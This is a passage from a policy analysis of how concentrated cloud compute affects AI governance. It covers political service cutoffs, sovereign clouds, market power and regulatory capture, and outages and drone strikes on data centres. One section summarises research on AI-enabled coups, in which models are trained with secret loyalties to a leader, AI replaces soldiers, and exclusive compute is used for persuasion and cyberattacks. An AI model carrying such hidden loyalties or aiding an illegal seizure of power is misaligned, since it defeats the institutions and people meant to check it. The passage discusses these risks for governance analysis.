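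Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data. This supports the argument that a provider can notice some breaches without reading content, though journalists noticed this one first, using sources that Microsoft didn't have. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon. If so, Microsoft's refusal probably ended only its own part in the surveillance.

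Many people who dislike the sanctions on the ICC approved of this decision, and many who support the sanctions objected to it. In each case, a customer lost a service that it couldn't replace immediately. The Israeli case differed because no court or legislature had decided anything, and Microsoft itself wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty.

### The US government and Anthropic

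In early 2026 Anthropic came close to losing its compute in a political dispute. It had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

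Taken literally, the announcement would have cut off almost all of Anthropic's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, and so does SpaceX, which later agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre. Because all these suppliers depended on one government's goodwill, having several gave Anthropic not much more protection against this threat than having one.

Anthropic replied that, by law, the designation could affect only work on military contracts. In March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside that work. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The dispute threatened Anthropic's cloud service, but the three providers did not cut it off. Anthropic's later filing for a share sale lists all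 three as suppliers.

The outcome somewhat supports the view that large providers can resist. Each had lawyers who could read the statute and enough revenue from Anthropic to make the effort worthwhile. They might have done less for a small developer. It also helped that Hegseth's announcement went further than the designation itself. A carefully drafted order would have been harder to set aside.

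### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that a country can keep running, under its own laws, even if a foreign government or company wants it to stop. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. A data centre on French soil gives France some legal sovereignty. Operational sovereignty also requires local staff, electricity, network connections and software that nobody can disable from abroad.

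European interest in alternatives grew after Khan lost his email account. Heise's *Criminal Court*, a German report from the time, quotes critics who said Europe urgently needed them. American companies have tried to meet the demand themselves. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which it runs through separate European companies.

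A European subsidiary with its own staff could keep working during a dispute between governments, and the lawsuit Microsoft has promised would at least delay an order to cut off service. But Amazon still owns its sovereign cloud, so the US can still claim jurisdiction over it through its American parent. Microsoft's promise also doesn't clearly cover sanctions on a single customer, such as those on Khan.

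The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option" for protecting the ICC, and that the Netherlands has discussed with the European Commission how to use it quickly. In the earlier formula, the statute would lower *q* for a company such as ProcoliX, because the company would risk punishment in Europe if it obeyed Washington. Some firms would still obey, since refusing would risk exclusion from the dollar system.

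Countries outside Europe want local capacity too. India's data-centre policy calls for domestic facilities to protect national interests, and the United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI campus with OpenAI and Oracle as its planned operators. The Emirates will gain jobs, electricity customers and territorial jurisdiction over the site, while the US will have leverage over it through both companies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that many government projects to build national AI compute similarly rely on the hyperscalers' infrastructure.

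Building without American companies is harder. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, for 12% of the projects in their dataset, and for 25% of those in France and the Netherlands. Every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed GPUs. Washington can't switch off chips that it has already allowed a country to install, but it can refuse to license the replacements the country needs every few years. Europe's publicly owned LUMI supercomputer in Finland has 11,912 GPUs, designed by the American company AMD. Even if each matched an H100, together they would provide less than 1% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

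A sovereign cloud for email and court documents is realistic within a few years, but one for training frontier models is a distant goal for almost every country. A sovereign cloud also shifts the power to cut off service rather than removing it. A French developer who uses a French state-backed cloud is less vulnerable to a cutoff by the US government but more vulnerable to one by the French government.

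Cutting off service for political reasons can shrink the trusted providers' coverage, just as strict customer rules can, because a country that builds its own computing capacity to escape American sanctions also escapes American safety rules. A government that wants to keep the power to stop dangerous AI projects therefore has a reason to use it rarely, and for purposes that other countries accept.

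### Could concentrated compute help someone seize power?

The most serious objection concerns a leader or company executive who wants to take control of a state illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such a person has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to process paperwork, and either group can refuse. If AI systems could do most of this work, that person would no longer need their consent.

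They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI developer could train models with a secret loyalty, which the models would keep when the military and other institutions adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

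Compute matters most to the third route. The number of copies of a model that a group can run depends on how many chips it controls, so access to a hyperscaler's fleet could do the work of a large staff of skilled workers. Control over providers also lets a group weaken its opponents by closing the accounts of a rival party, a newspaper or another AI developer. A rule that requires frontier work to run with a few companies would concentrate both powers in those companies.

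Supporters of concentration can reply that a few providers are easier to supervise. A legislature could station inspectors at five companies, demand regular records of large workloads and question every chief executive, but it could hardly do that with 500 companies. A plot that needs a million accelerators would also be hard to hide if the only places with that many chips were already under inspection.

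Suppose a plot needs a third of the world's compute, and each provider has an independent 10% chance of joining it. If three providers split the world's compute equally, the plotters need only one accomplice, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If 30 providers split it equally, the plotters need ten accomplices, and the chance falls to about 1 in 2,200. Three providers would need extraordinarily good supervision to be as safe. But if the plot needs only a thirtieth of the compute, one accomplice among the 30 is enough, and the chance of finding one is 96%. Spreading compute across more providers therefore protects against plots that need a lot of it, but can make small plots easier.

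As with the ban, this calculation assumes that the providers decide separately. That assumption fits a rogue executive reasonably well, but not a president who can threaten every American provider at once. Supervision may also fail against a president, depending on who the inspectors report to. If they report to the head of government, they would give a president planning a coup accurate information about where the compute is and direct contact with the people running it. They would be a real obstacle if they answered instead to a legislature or an independent court.

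The number of companies may matter less than the number of governments and institutions that can say no. Five providers spread across several democracies whose courts can block unlawful orders are a stronger safeguard than thirty providers under a single president.

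## Market power and regulatory capture

Cloud companies can influence who develops advanced AI without a government order. They choose which customers get scarce chips first, set the terms on which customers can leave, and own shares in some of the laboratories they supply. They also lobby the governments that regulate them. Power over customers and power over regulators have different causes, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other, though critics of the trusted-provider proposal often treat them as one problem.

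### Power over customers and power over rules

A company has market power if it can profitably keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, despite losing some customers. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules or their enforcement for its own benefit and against the public interest. A company can have great market power without having captured its regulator, and large companies regularly lose to regulators in competition cases.

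Small companies can also capture a regulator. No single dental practice in North Carolina had much market power, but practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state board that regulated dentistry. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth-whitening businesses, the board ordered those businesses to stop. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from federal competition law. Fifty neoclouds with a good trade association could capture a compute regulator in a similar way, so breaking up the hyperscalers would not by itself prevent capture.

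### How a provider can use its position

The best evidence on market power in AI compute comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found in the companies' internal documents, though the published version often omits the name of the company that wrote them.

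When chips are scarce, cloud providers decide which customers wait. One cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs, and that this was driving hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it was turning away start-ups that needed a burst of GPU capacity but couldn't commit to long contracts. A provider can do this without any hostile motive, because a customer who signs for five years is worth more, but the effect on the start-up is much the same as if the provider had meant to shut it out.

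Customers who want to leave a cloud provider face fees for moving their data out (egress fees) and technical barriers. For example, software written for Amazon's Trainium chips has to be partly rewritten to run on another company's chips. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

These barriers let a provider charge more than its rivals without losing customers. If a customer pays *B* a year, would spend *K* on moving and expects to stay with its next provider for *T* years, it saves money by leaving only if a rival is cheaper by more than *K*/(*B* × *T*). With a bill of $1 billion a year, moving costs of $150 million and a three-year horizon, the current provider can charge up to about 5% more than its rivals before the customer would gain by leaving.

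Minimum-spend contracts make switching providers even harder. A customer that has committed to spend $1 billion on capacity this year must pay that amount even if it moves the work elsewhere. Rivals can compete vigorously for the customer before it signs, but they have little chance of winning the committed spending afterwards.

Providers also invest in the laboratories that rent from them. The table shows the amounts that were public when the FTC's study appeared.

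| Partnership | Investment by the cloud company | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends all of it on that company's cloud. If the computing costs the company $2.5 billion to supply, it has in effect paid $2.5 billion for shares worth $4 billion. An investment fund with no data centres would have to pay the full $4 billion. One cloud company also noted that if the laboratory ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Cloud companies can therefore afford to outbid other investors.

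Both sides gain from a deal that combines an investment with a cloud contract, and the laboratory gets computing power it could not otherwise afford. But the laboratory chooses its supplier and its investor together, and may accept a longer commitment than it would have signed for computing alone. One cloud company has said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the FTC's staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

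Cloud providers also compete with their own customers. The FTC noted that all three cloud companies in its study develop AI models. At least one could see how many customers its partner had, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company had its own competitive model. At least one contract effectively stopped a developer from offering users a better model directly than through its partner's cloud.

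These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted and what their contracts allowed, but weaker evidence of harm, because the FTC's staff studied only three partnerships and did not measure the effect on prices or rival developers. The staff said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law.

### Three competition inquiries

The American inquiry seems to have stopped with the FTC's study. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the study's significance was uncertain under the Trump administration, and the agency does not appear to have brought a case based on it since then.

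The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025) that competition in cloud services was not working well. In 2024, Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of sales of rented computing power, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. Using the lowest shares in the CMA's ranges, the three largest companies alone contribute 30² + 30² + 5², or 1,825.

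A high market share doesn't prove market power, because a company can win most of a market by being better, so the CMA also looked at profits and customers' behaviour. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, and fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Low switching can also reflect satisfaction, but the CMA found that fees and technical differences deterred many customers from switching. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, on total spending of £10.5 billion.

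The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licences. Amazon and Google have to buy products such as Windows Server from Microsoft to offer them on their own clouds, and have sometimes paid more for them than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. The companies disputed the findings, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*.

The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose tailored rules on each. By June 2026 the CMA was investigating Microsoft for that status (Adshead, *The £1,100 lock-in*, 2026). In October it was concerned that Microsoft made switching too difficult (Woollacott, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). A designation covering business software was then possible (Hale, *Microsoft set for further crackdown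 from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance*, 2026). The CMA's plans for Amazon are less clear.

The European Union has acted most firmly. In November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on large digital companies designated as gatekeepers. In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds were gatekeepers even though neither met the Act's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

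The European Commission confirmed on 8 December 2026 that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services fall under the Digital Markets Act, and gave both companies six months to comply. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, nearly two decades of market leadership, and proprietary features that make it hard for customers to leave. The Commission is still considering whether the cloud market needs further rules, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*.

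The Act places a general duty on gatekeepers not to use their business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which is directly relevant to the FTC's findings. If the Commission enforces this duty for cloud services, Amazon could not share what it learns from hosting European AI companies with the teams that build its own models.

The British and European findings mainly describe ordinary cloud computing, such as hosting a retailer's website or storing a hospital's records. The CMA treated rented AI accelerators as a different service, bought by a small number of customers, mostly AI developers. The switching rate of under 1% is therefore weak evidence of how easily Anthropic or OpenAI can change supplier. The CMA judged in 2025 that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud. It also concluded that minimum-spend contracts, in their current form, did not harm competition,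 because rivals could still bid against them profitably.

### Several suppliers and Colossus 1

The largest developers have added suppliers quickly. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when their partnership began in 2019, but OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. The FTC's concern about exclusivity was reasonable for the contracts its staff read, but these newer deals have made it partly outdated.

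SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, even though SpaceX owns a competing AI developer. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, a newer site. A company trying to deny compute to its competitors would be unlikely to make such a deal.

But Anthropic may have paid a high price. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If OpenAI used about 1 million H100-equivalents on average, each cost about $16,000 for the year. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which would bring the annual cost to roughly $21,000. At that price, $15 billion would rent about 720,000 H100-equivalents, so Anthropic paid a premium unless it received more than 400,000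 from Colossus 2. Epoch AI also thinks the premium may have been large.

A large premium would be consistent with a market in which chips are scarce and even the biggest buyers have few alternatives. It wouldn't show that any one provider has market power, because a shortage raises prices in a competitive market too. There would be evidence of market power if a provider left chips idle to keep prices up, or refused a rival's offer even though it was the best it had.

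Having several suppliers also gives a company less independence than it seems to. Marciniak points out that competing AI models may all depend on the same cloud company or chipmaker. OpenAI can move work between Microsoft and Oracle, but if it rents Nvidia chips from both, it still depends on Nvidia. A start-up that needs 500 chips for a month can't do what Anthropic did and get a data centre for $15 billion a year.

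Anthropic's new suppliers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, are not among the five American hyperscalers. A trusted-provider rule that allowed only those five to host frontier work would have denied the company both suppliers in a year of shortage, and the five would have known this when they negotiated with Anthropic. If the rule had instead admitted any company that passed a security test, CoreWeave and SpaceX could have qualified.

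### What would count as capture

Companies ask for rules that would profit them whether the rules are good or bad, so such a request is weak evidence of a rule's merit.

Large companies' public support for a proposed rule is only weak evidence of regulatory capture, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% suspicion that the rule is the product of capture, and that large companies publicly support 90% of captured rules and 70% of sound rules that also suit them. Learning that they support this rule raises the suspicion only to about 24%. Now suppose the observer finds a clause that matches a company's private draft and favours that company over equally safe rivals, and officials give no other explanation for it. If such clauses appear in 50% of captured rules and 5% of sound ones, the suspicion rises from 20% to about 71%.

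Judging from this example, whose numbers are invented, evidence of regulatory capture would probably include drafts and meeting records, terms that exclude competitors without making anyone safer, and officials' rejection of independent advice without giving a reason. Whether a company got what it wanted is also relevant, though it may have succeeded because it was right.

### Incumbents as authors of the rules

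In its May 2023 white paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft proposed that developers should need a licence for highly capable models and should run them only in licensed AI data centres. Their operators would have to meet security requirements and know who their customers were. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and already had many large, well-staffed data centres, so it could expect to qualify more easily than a new company.

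Shortly before President Biden's October 2023 order, the technology newsletter Interconnected wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI had been pushing for rules that would require cloud providers to verify their customers. It called this a classic example of regulatory capture because the rules would strengthen the incumbents. Yet it supported the checks, arguing that large cloud companies already serve banks and so have the staff and systems to verify customers. This capacity is a good reason to give large providers the job, but it also explains why they would benefit from the rules.

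The accusation of regulatory capture rests on who proposed the idea and who would benefit, but the outcome doesn't support it very well. Biden's order led to a proposed rule on foreign customers, without any licence for data centres, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule. Researchers with no cloud business to protect, such as Egan and Heim, also proposed customer checks in 2023. Microsoft's proposal clearly shows an incumbent trying to shape the rules to fit its strengths, but it isn't clear evidence of capture.

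The plan for licensed data centres carried the greater risk, because officials can keep rivals out entirely by refusing them a licence, while customer checks add to rivals' costs. The plan's effect on competition would have depended on details that Microsoft could have helped to write, such as the minimum size of an applicant or the certificates an applicant needed.

### Compliance costs, and Oracle's objection

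A company can want an expensive rule if the rule costs its rivals more. Suppose a new standard costs a hyperscaler $100 million a year, and smaller competitors leave the market because they can't afford it. If the hyperscaler gains $1 billion in annual sales at a 20% profit margin, it earns an extra $200 million and comes out $100 million ahead after paying for the standard. But if the standard reduces its sales by $1 billion, it loses $300 million. An incumbent's support for a rule therefore depends heavily on how the rule affects its sales.

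Oracle's attack on the AI Diffusion Rule fits the second case. On 5 January 2025, before the government had published the rule, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck predicted in a blog post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to China. Nobody can check that figure because the rule never took effect, but it looks high for a rule that let approved companies keep building abroad.

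Glueck's complaint about costs was more specific. Approved data centres would have had to meet FedRAMP High, a security standard written for sensitive government data. He wrote that thousands of existing commercial data centres did not meet it and had no reason to, and that the process was "not for the faint of heart". Oracle had been through that process, and if a company of its size found it difficult, a small neocloud would probably have found it much harder.

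Oracle was nevertheless one of the companies best placed to win approval, and Glueck said the rule's supporters in government presented it as protection for American hyperscalers. He rejected that protection, writing that "we don't need a ride". Oracle had ordinary commercial reasons to reject it, because it rents out large clusters abroad and the rule's percentage limits would have left it with less room in middle-tier countries than Google.

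The Trump administration dropped the rule after protests from industry and allied governments. This was a success for Oracle, and industries can capture regulators by weakening rules as well as writing them. But capture may not explain the decision, because Oracle argued in public, foreign governments wanted the same result, and the new president had his own views on export policy. The November 2026 replacement also didn't give Oracle everything it might have wanted, since it makes American companies apply for a licence before renting large amounts of compute abroad to Chinese customers.

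The replacement's exclusion for companies with US headquarters deserves more suspicion because it favours American providers over equally secure allied ones, though officials can argue that American companies are easier to punish. The case for capture would be much stronger with proof that a hyperscaler had asked for the exclusion and that officials had no evidence for their argument.

### Exemptions for trusted American companies

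Lawmakers have considered similar exemptions. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. An exemption would have let approved "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres abroad with fewer licences.

That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. Its two parts would have given them earlier access to scarce chips and made it easier for them to expand overseas. Nvidia, which would have lost some freedom to choose its customers, opposed it. Congress left the measure out of the final defence law.

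The exemption comes closer to what critics fear than Microsoft's 2023 proposal does, because it would have given providers approved as "trusted" a commercial advantage. It would reward good security if a neocloud could meet the approval conditions at a reasonable cost, but it would mostly reward size if only a handful of companies could meet them.

Incumbents have taken opposite sides even on the same bill, as cloud companies and Nvidia did. On the Diffusion Rule, Microsoft took a more selective position than Oracle. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits for middle-tier countries but keep the security standards. Each company favoured the requirements it could meet cheaply and opposed those that would limit its sales.

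This kind of disagreement makes it harder for the industry to capture a regulator as a bloc, since each side has a motive to expose the other's self-serving arguments. It protects smaller companies less well, because Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia can all afford lobbyists, while a neocloud with 10,000 chips may hear about a damaging clause only after it has become law.

### Regulators who depend on the industry

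Officials can also come to share an industry's view because the industry taught them what they know. To set a compute threshold, a regulator has to understand chip utilisation, network layouts and billing records, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would regulate. Even independent researchers rely on these companies, as Heim and colleagues did when they asked cloud companies what the companies could measure.

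Regulators who avoid the industry can miss practical problems. Glueck complained that the Biden administration had not consulted companies on the Diffusion Rule. He listed questions he thought the rule had left open, including whether replacing old chips with new ones would count towards a country's cap, and what would happen to a bank that kept a cloud company's equipment in its own building. Officials could have answered both questions if they had heard about them.

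The competition inquiries suggest a better way to get the information. The FTC used its legal power to demand internal documents, which let its staff compare a company's public statements with what its managers told each other. The European Commission spoke to customers, smaller cloud companies and software makers as well as to Amazon and Microsoft. A compute regulator that did both would still need industry knowledge, but no single company could control what it learned.

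### Companies too important to punish

The fewer providers a government approves, the harder it becomes to remove one. If *n* equally large providers carry all frontier work and one loses its approval, the workload of each remaining provider rises by 1/(*n* − 1). That is about 5% with 20 providers, which they might manage, and 25% with five, which they probably couldn't manage during a chip shortage. All five would know this, so the threat of removal would not deter them much.

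Governments are also customers of the cloud providers they regulate. The CMA found that Microsoft and Amazon appear to be the largest cloud providers to the British public sector. A minister who wanted to penalize either company severely would have to consider the effect on the government's own computing.

Fines avoid some of this difficulty, because a company can pay a fine and keep running. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches. The European Commission has stayed far below these limits. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, when a tenth of either company's revenue would have been well over €10 billion. Low fines don't prove that regulators were afraid, since they can also reflect a short or uncertain breach.

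Better evidence of leniency toward large providers would be a case where a regulator revoked a small provider's approval for a breach but only warned a large provider for the same breach. No approval scheme for AI compute has run long enough to allow that comparison. A regulator could make such leniency easier to detect by publishing the penalty for every breach and the reasons for it.

### Would narrow duties harm competition?

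The main reply to these worries comes from Heim and colleagues, who say that duties limited to the largest providers and customers would have little effect on competition. They make this point in a footnote and add that the question needs a broader analysis. Elsewhere they concede that oversight may affect competition in AI and could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

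The reply is largely convincing for record keeping and customer checks. A cluster of 38,000 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in Biden's order within 90 days, would cost over $1 billion in chips alone at $30,000 each. Even if compliance cost its owner $20 million a year, the price of the hardware would be a far greater obstacle to a new competitor. Duties that apply only to the largest companies may even help smaller ones slightly, by leaving them with less paperwork.

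The burden is heaviest for a company that has just grown large enough to be covered. A neocloud with a single frontier contract worth $100 million a year would spend 20% of that revenue on the same $20 million programme, while a hyperscaler with $10 billion in such contracts would spend 0.2%. The cost would also have been negligible for SpaceX, whose first large contract was worth up to $15 billion a year. Some neoclouds might stay below the threshold to avoid the cost, which would remove the companies most likely to challenge the incumbents. A regulator could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as a provider grows.

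A closed list would have a much larger effect. If the five American hyperscalers took over all the compute that others owned at the end of 2025, in proportion to their existing shares, each one's share would rise by 41%. Because the concentration measure squares those shares, their contribution to it would almost double.

The reply from Heim and colleagues also does not address what a provider learns by checking its customers, which may be a bigger problem than cost. The FTC's documents show that cloud companies already valued such information about their partners for planning data centres and developing their own models. A safety rule could oblige Anthropic to give Google more of it, even if the checks cost little. To keep the effect on competition small, the rule would have to forbid providers from using safety records for any other purpose, and someone independent of the providers would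 have to check that they complied.

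## Outages and physical attacks

Customers of a trusted provider can lose service even when nobody has decided to cut them off. Software fails, power cables break, and in March 2026 drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. If most frontier AI ran in a few companies' data centres, a single outage could stop more of it at once.

### Three kinds of single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops a whole system because nothing else can take over its work. In cloud computing, it can be a company, a region or a shared control system.

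A cloud provider is a single point of failure for any customer who has no contract with another provider. Providers group their data centres by area into regions, such as London or Northern Virginia. They usually divide each region into several zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire in one zone doesn't stop the others. A war or a software fault can still stop the whole region.

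A shared control system, or control plane, is software that manages machines at many sites. It starts and stops them, checks who may use them and sends out their settings. A company's hundred data centres can all fail together, even with separate buildings and generators, because they run on instructions from the same software, and a bad instruction can reach all of them within seconds. Work already under way often continues. BTW Media explains that problems begin when an application needs a new machine, a changed setting or a move to a backup site, since all of these go through the control plane.

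### Amazon and Microsoft in October 2025

Amazon's failure began shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, and lasted 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a database in Northern Virginia that many of the company's other services rely on. Amazon ran three copies of the program that updates the database's internet addresses so that losing one would do no harm, but the fault could happen only because there was more than one copy. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the address record empty, and other machines could no longer find the database.

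Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, so most of the disruption came from knock-on effects. Amazon's servers had lost contact with the system that manages them, and when they all tried to reconnect, that system fell so far behind that their requests expired before it could finish processing them. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering the system. Servers that customers were already using kept running, but attempts to start new ones failed for hours.

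Most of the damage stayed in one region, but some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to manage their servers. For about an hour and a half, Amazon's data-analysis service also turned away some users in every region because it looked up their permissions in Northern Virginia. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that people lost access to ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and that Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, had problems. OpenAI rented most of its computing power from companies other than Amazon, so ChatGPT presumably depended on Amazon for some smaller part of the service. Such dependencies don't appear in figures on chip ownership.

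Nine days later Microsoft had a worldwide failure in Azure Front Door, a system with more than 200 sites that receives internet traffic and passes it on to customers' applications. Two versions of its control software had together produced settings that the sites couldn't process, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla's *Azure Front Door* (2025). Microsoft sends new settings out in stages and checks each stage before starting the next, but these settings caused a crash only after a delay, so every check passed. They had also replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft keeps for undoing bad changes. The disruption lasted eight hours and 20 minutes, according to a notice relayed in IsDown's *Information* (2025). Tiwari and colleagues don't single out any AI service, but a chatbot that received its users' traffic through Front Door would have been unreachable even if its chips were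 working.

In an earlier Front Door failure, on 9 October, the safeguards blocked a bad setting, but engineers then bypassed them during a manual clean-up. Microsoft has since prevented such bypasses and lengthened the rollout of new settings from 5–10 minutes to about 45. The slower rollout is safer, but customers wait longer for their own changes, including urgent security fixes.

Google had suffered a similar failure in June 2025. According to its report, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the program that checks whether each request is within its customer's limits. BTW Media reports that the outage lasted nearly seven and a half hours and affected more than 50 services, including Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. Requiring every large AI job to pass an automatic safety check would add another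 such program, and a fault in it could block lawful customers everywhere.

### More failures in 2026

The table lists five failures from the second half of 2026. Details of the Oregon and London failures come from Google Cloud (2026), details of the two September failures come from Microsoft's *Azure status history*, and the times of the last failure come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

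| Date | What failed | Duration | Spread | AI services known to be affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Google's core cloud services in Oregon | 2 h 22 min | One region | None named |
| 29 September | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service in Sweden | 5 h 55 min | One region | OpenAI models rented through Microsoft |
| 30 September | Microsoft's control system for network gateways | 5 h 45 min | 33 regions | None named |
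| 20 October | Power at a Google site in London | About 6 h | One zone, with errors across the region | Speech-to-Text |
| 12–13 November | The gateways to Microsoft 365 | 23 h 50 min | 74 countries | Microsoft 365 Copilot |

In the Swedish case, the fault lay in supporting software rather than in the chips that ran OpenAI's models. Microsoft updated a supporting program at the busiest time of day and cleared its stored data, so requests to another system rose to about 20 times their normal level. Automatic health checks then mistook overloaded machines for broken ones and kept restarting them, which left fewer machines working. Customers who had chosen to keep their requests in one region, as a hospital or government might for legal reasons, had less protection than those whose contracts let Microsoft send their requests to other regions.

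The next day's failure, across 33 regions, ended better than the Front Door failure. Gateways that couldn't fetch their settings for about 30 minutes switched to locally stored copies, and connections returned hours before engineers repaired the control system. Microsoft said in its review that customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the impact.

An underground cable fault cut power to a Google Cloud zone in London, and the backup generators didn't start because of an error in their control logic. Traffic from the failed zone then overloaded the zones meant to replace it, which prolonged the disruption, according to *Google Cloud* (2026), a German trade-press report. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) lists speech recognition among the affected products, but not Vertex AI.

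Backup arrangements also spread the November failure at Microsoft. An update in July had introduced a defect that caused no trouble until the servers were under heavy load. The company had tested the update on weaker machines, where the defect was less serious. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. The preliminary report attributed part of the overload to capacity lost to an unrelated problem, but the final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes that loss to planned maintenance.

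*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by an outage in November, probably because they use Microsoft's office software. It also lists repeated failures of Anthropic's Claude in August and one failure of Google's Gemini. A developer's own systems can fail too, and a more reliable cloud provider would not prevent that.

### The attacks in the Gulf

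On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the US and Israel, drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), though some reports treat all three as direct hits. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region again later that month. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the strike in the Emirates was the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

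The attack defeated the usual backup plan, which was to keep copies of a system in more than one zone. Amazon has three zones in the Emirates, and the strikes knocked out two of them at the same time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Zones protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two buildings on the same day. But an attacker can choose to hit several at once, and zones in the same region have to be fairly close together to keep their copies of data up to date.

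The strikes are known to have disrupted mainly ordinary services such as banking, payments and food delivery. The US military was running an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The strikes are good evidence that data centres have become military targets, but they don't show what happens when a state attacks a site that trains or serves frontier models.

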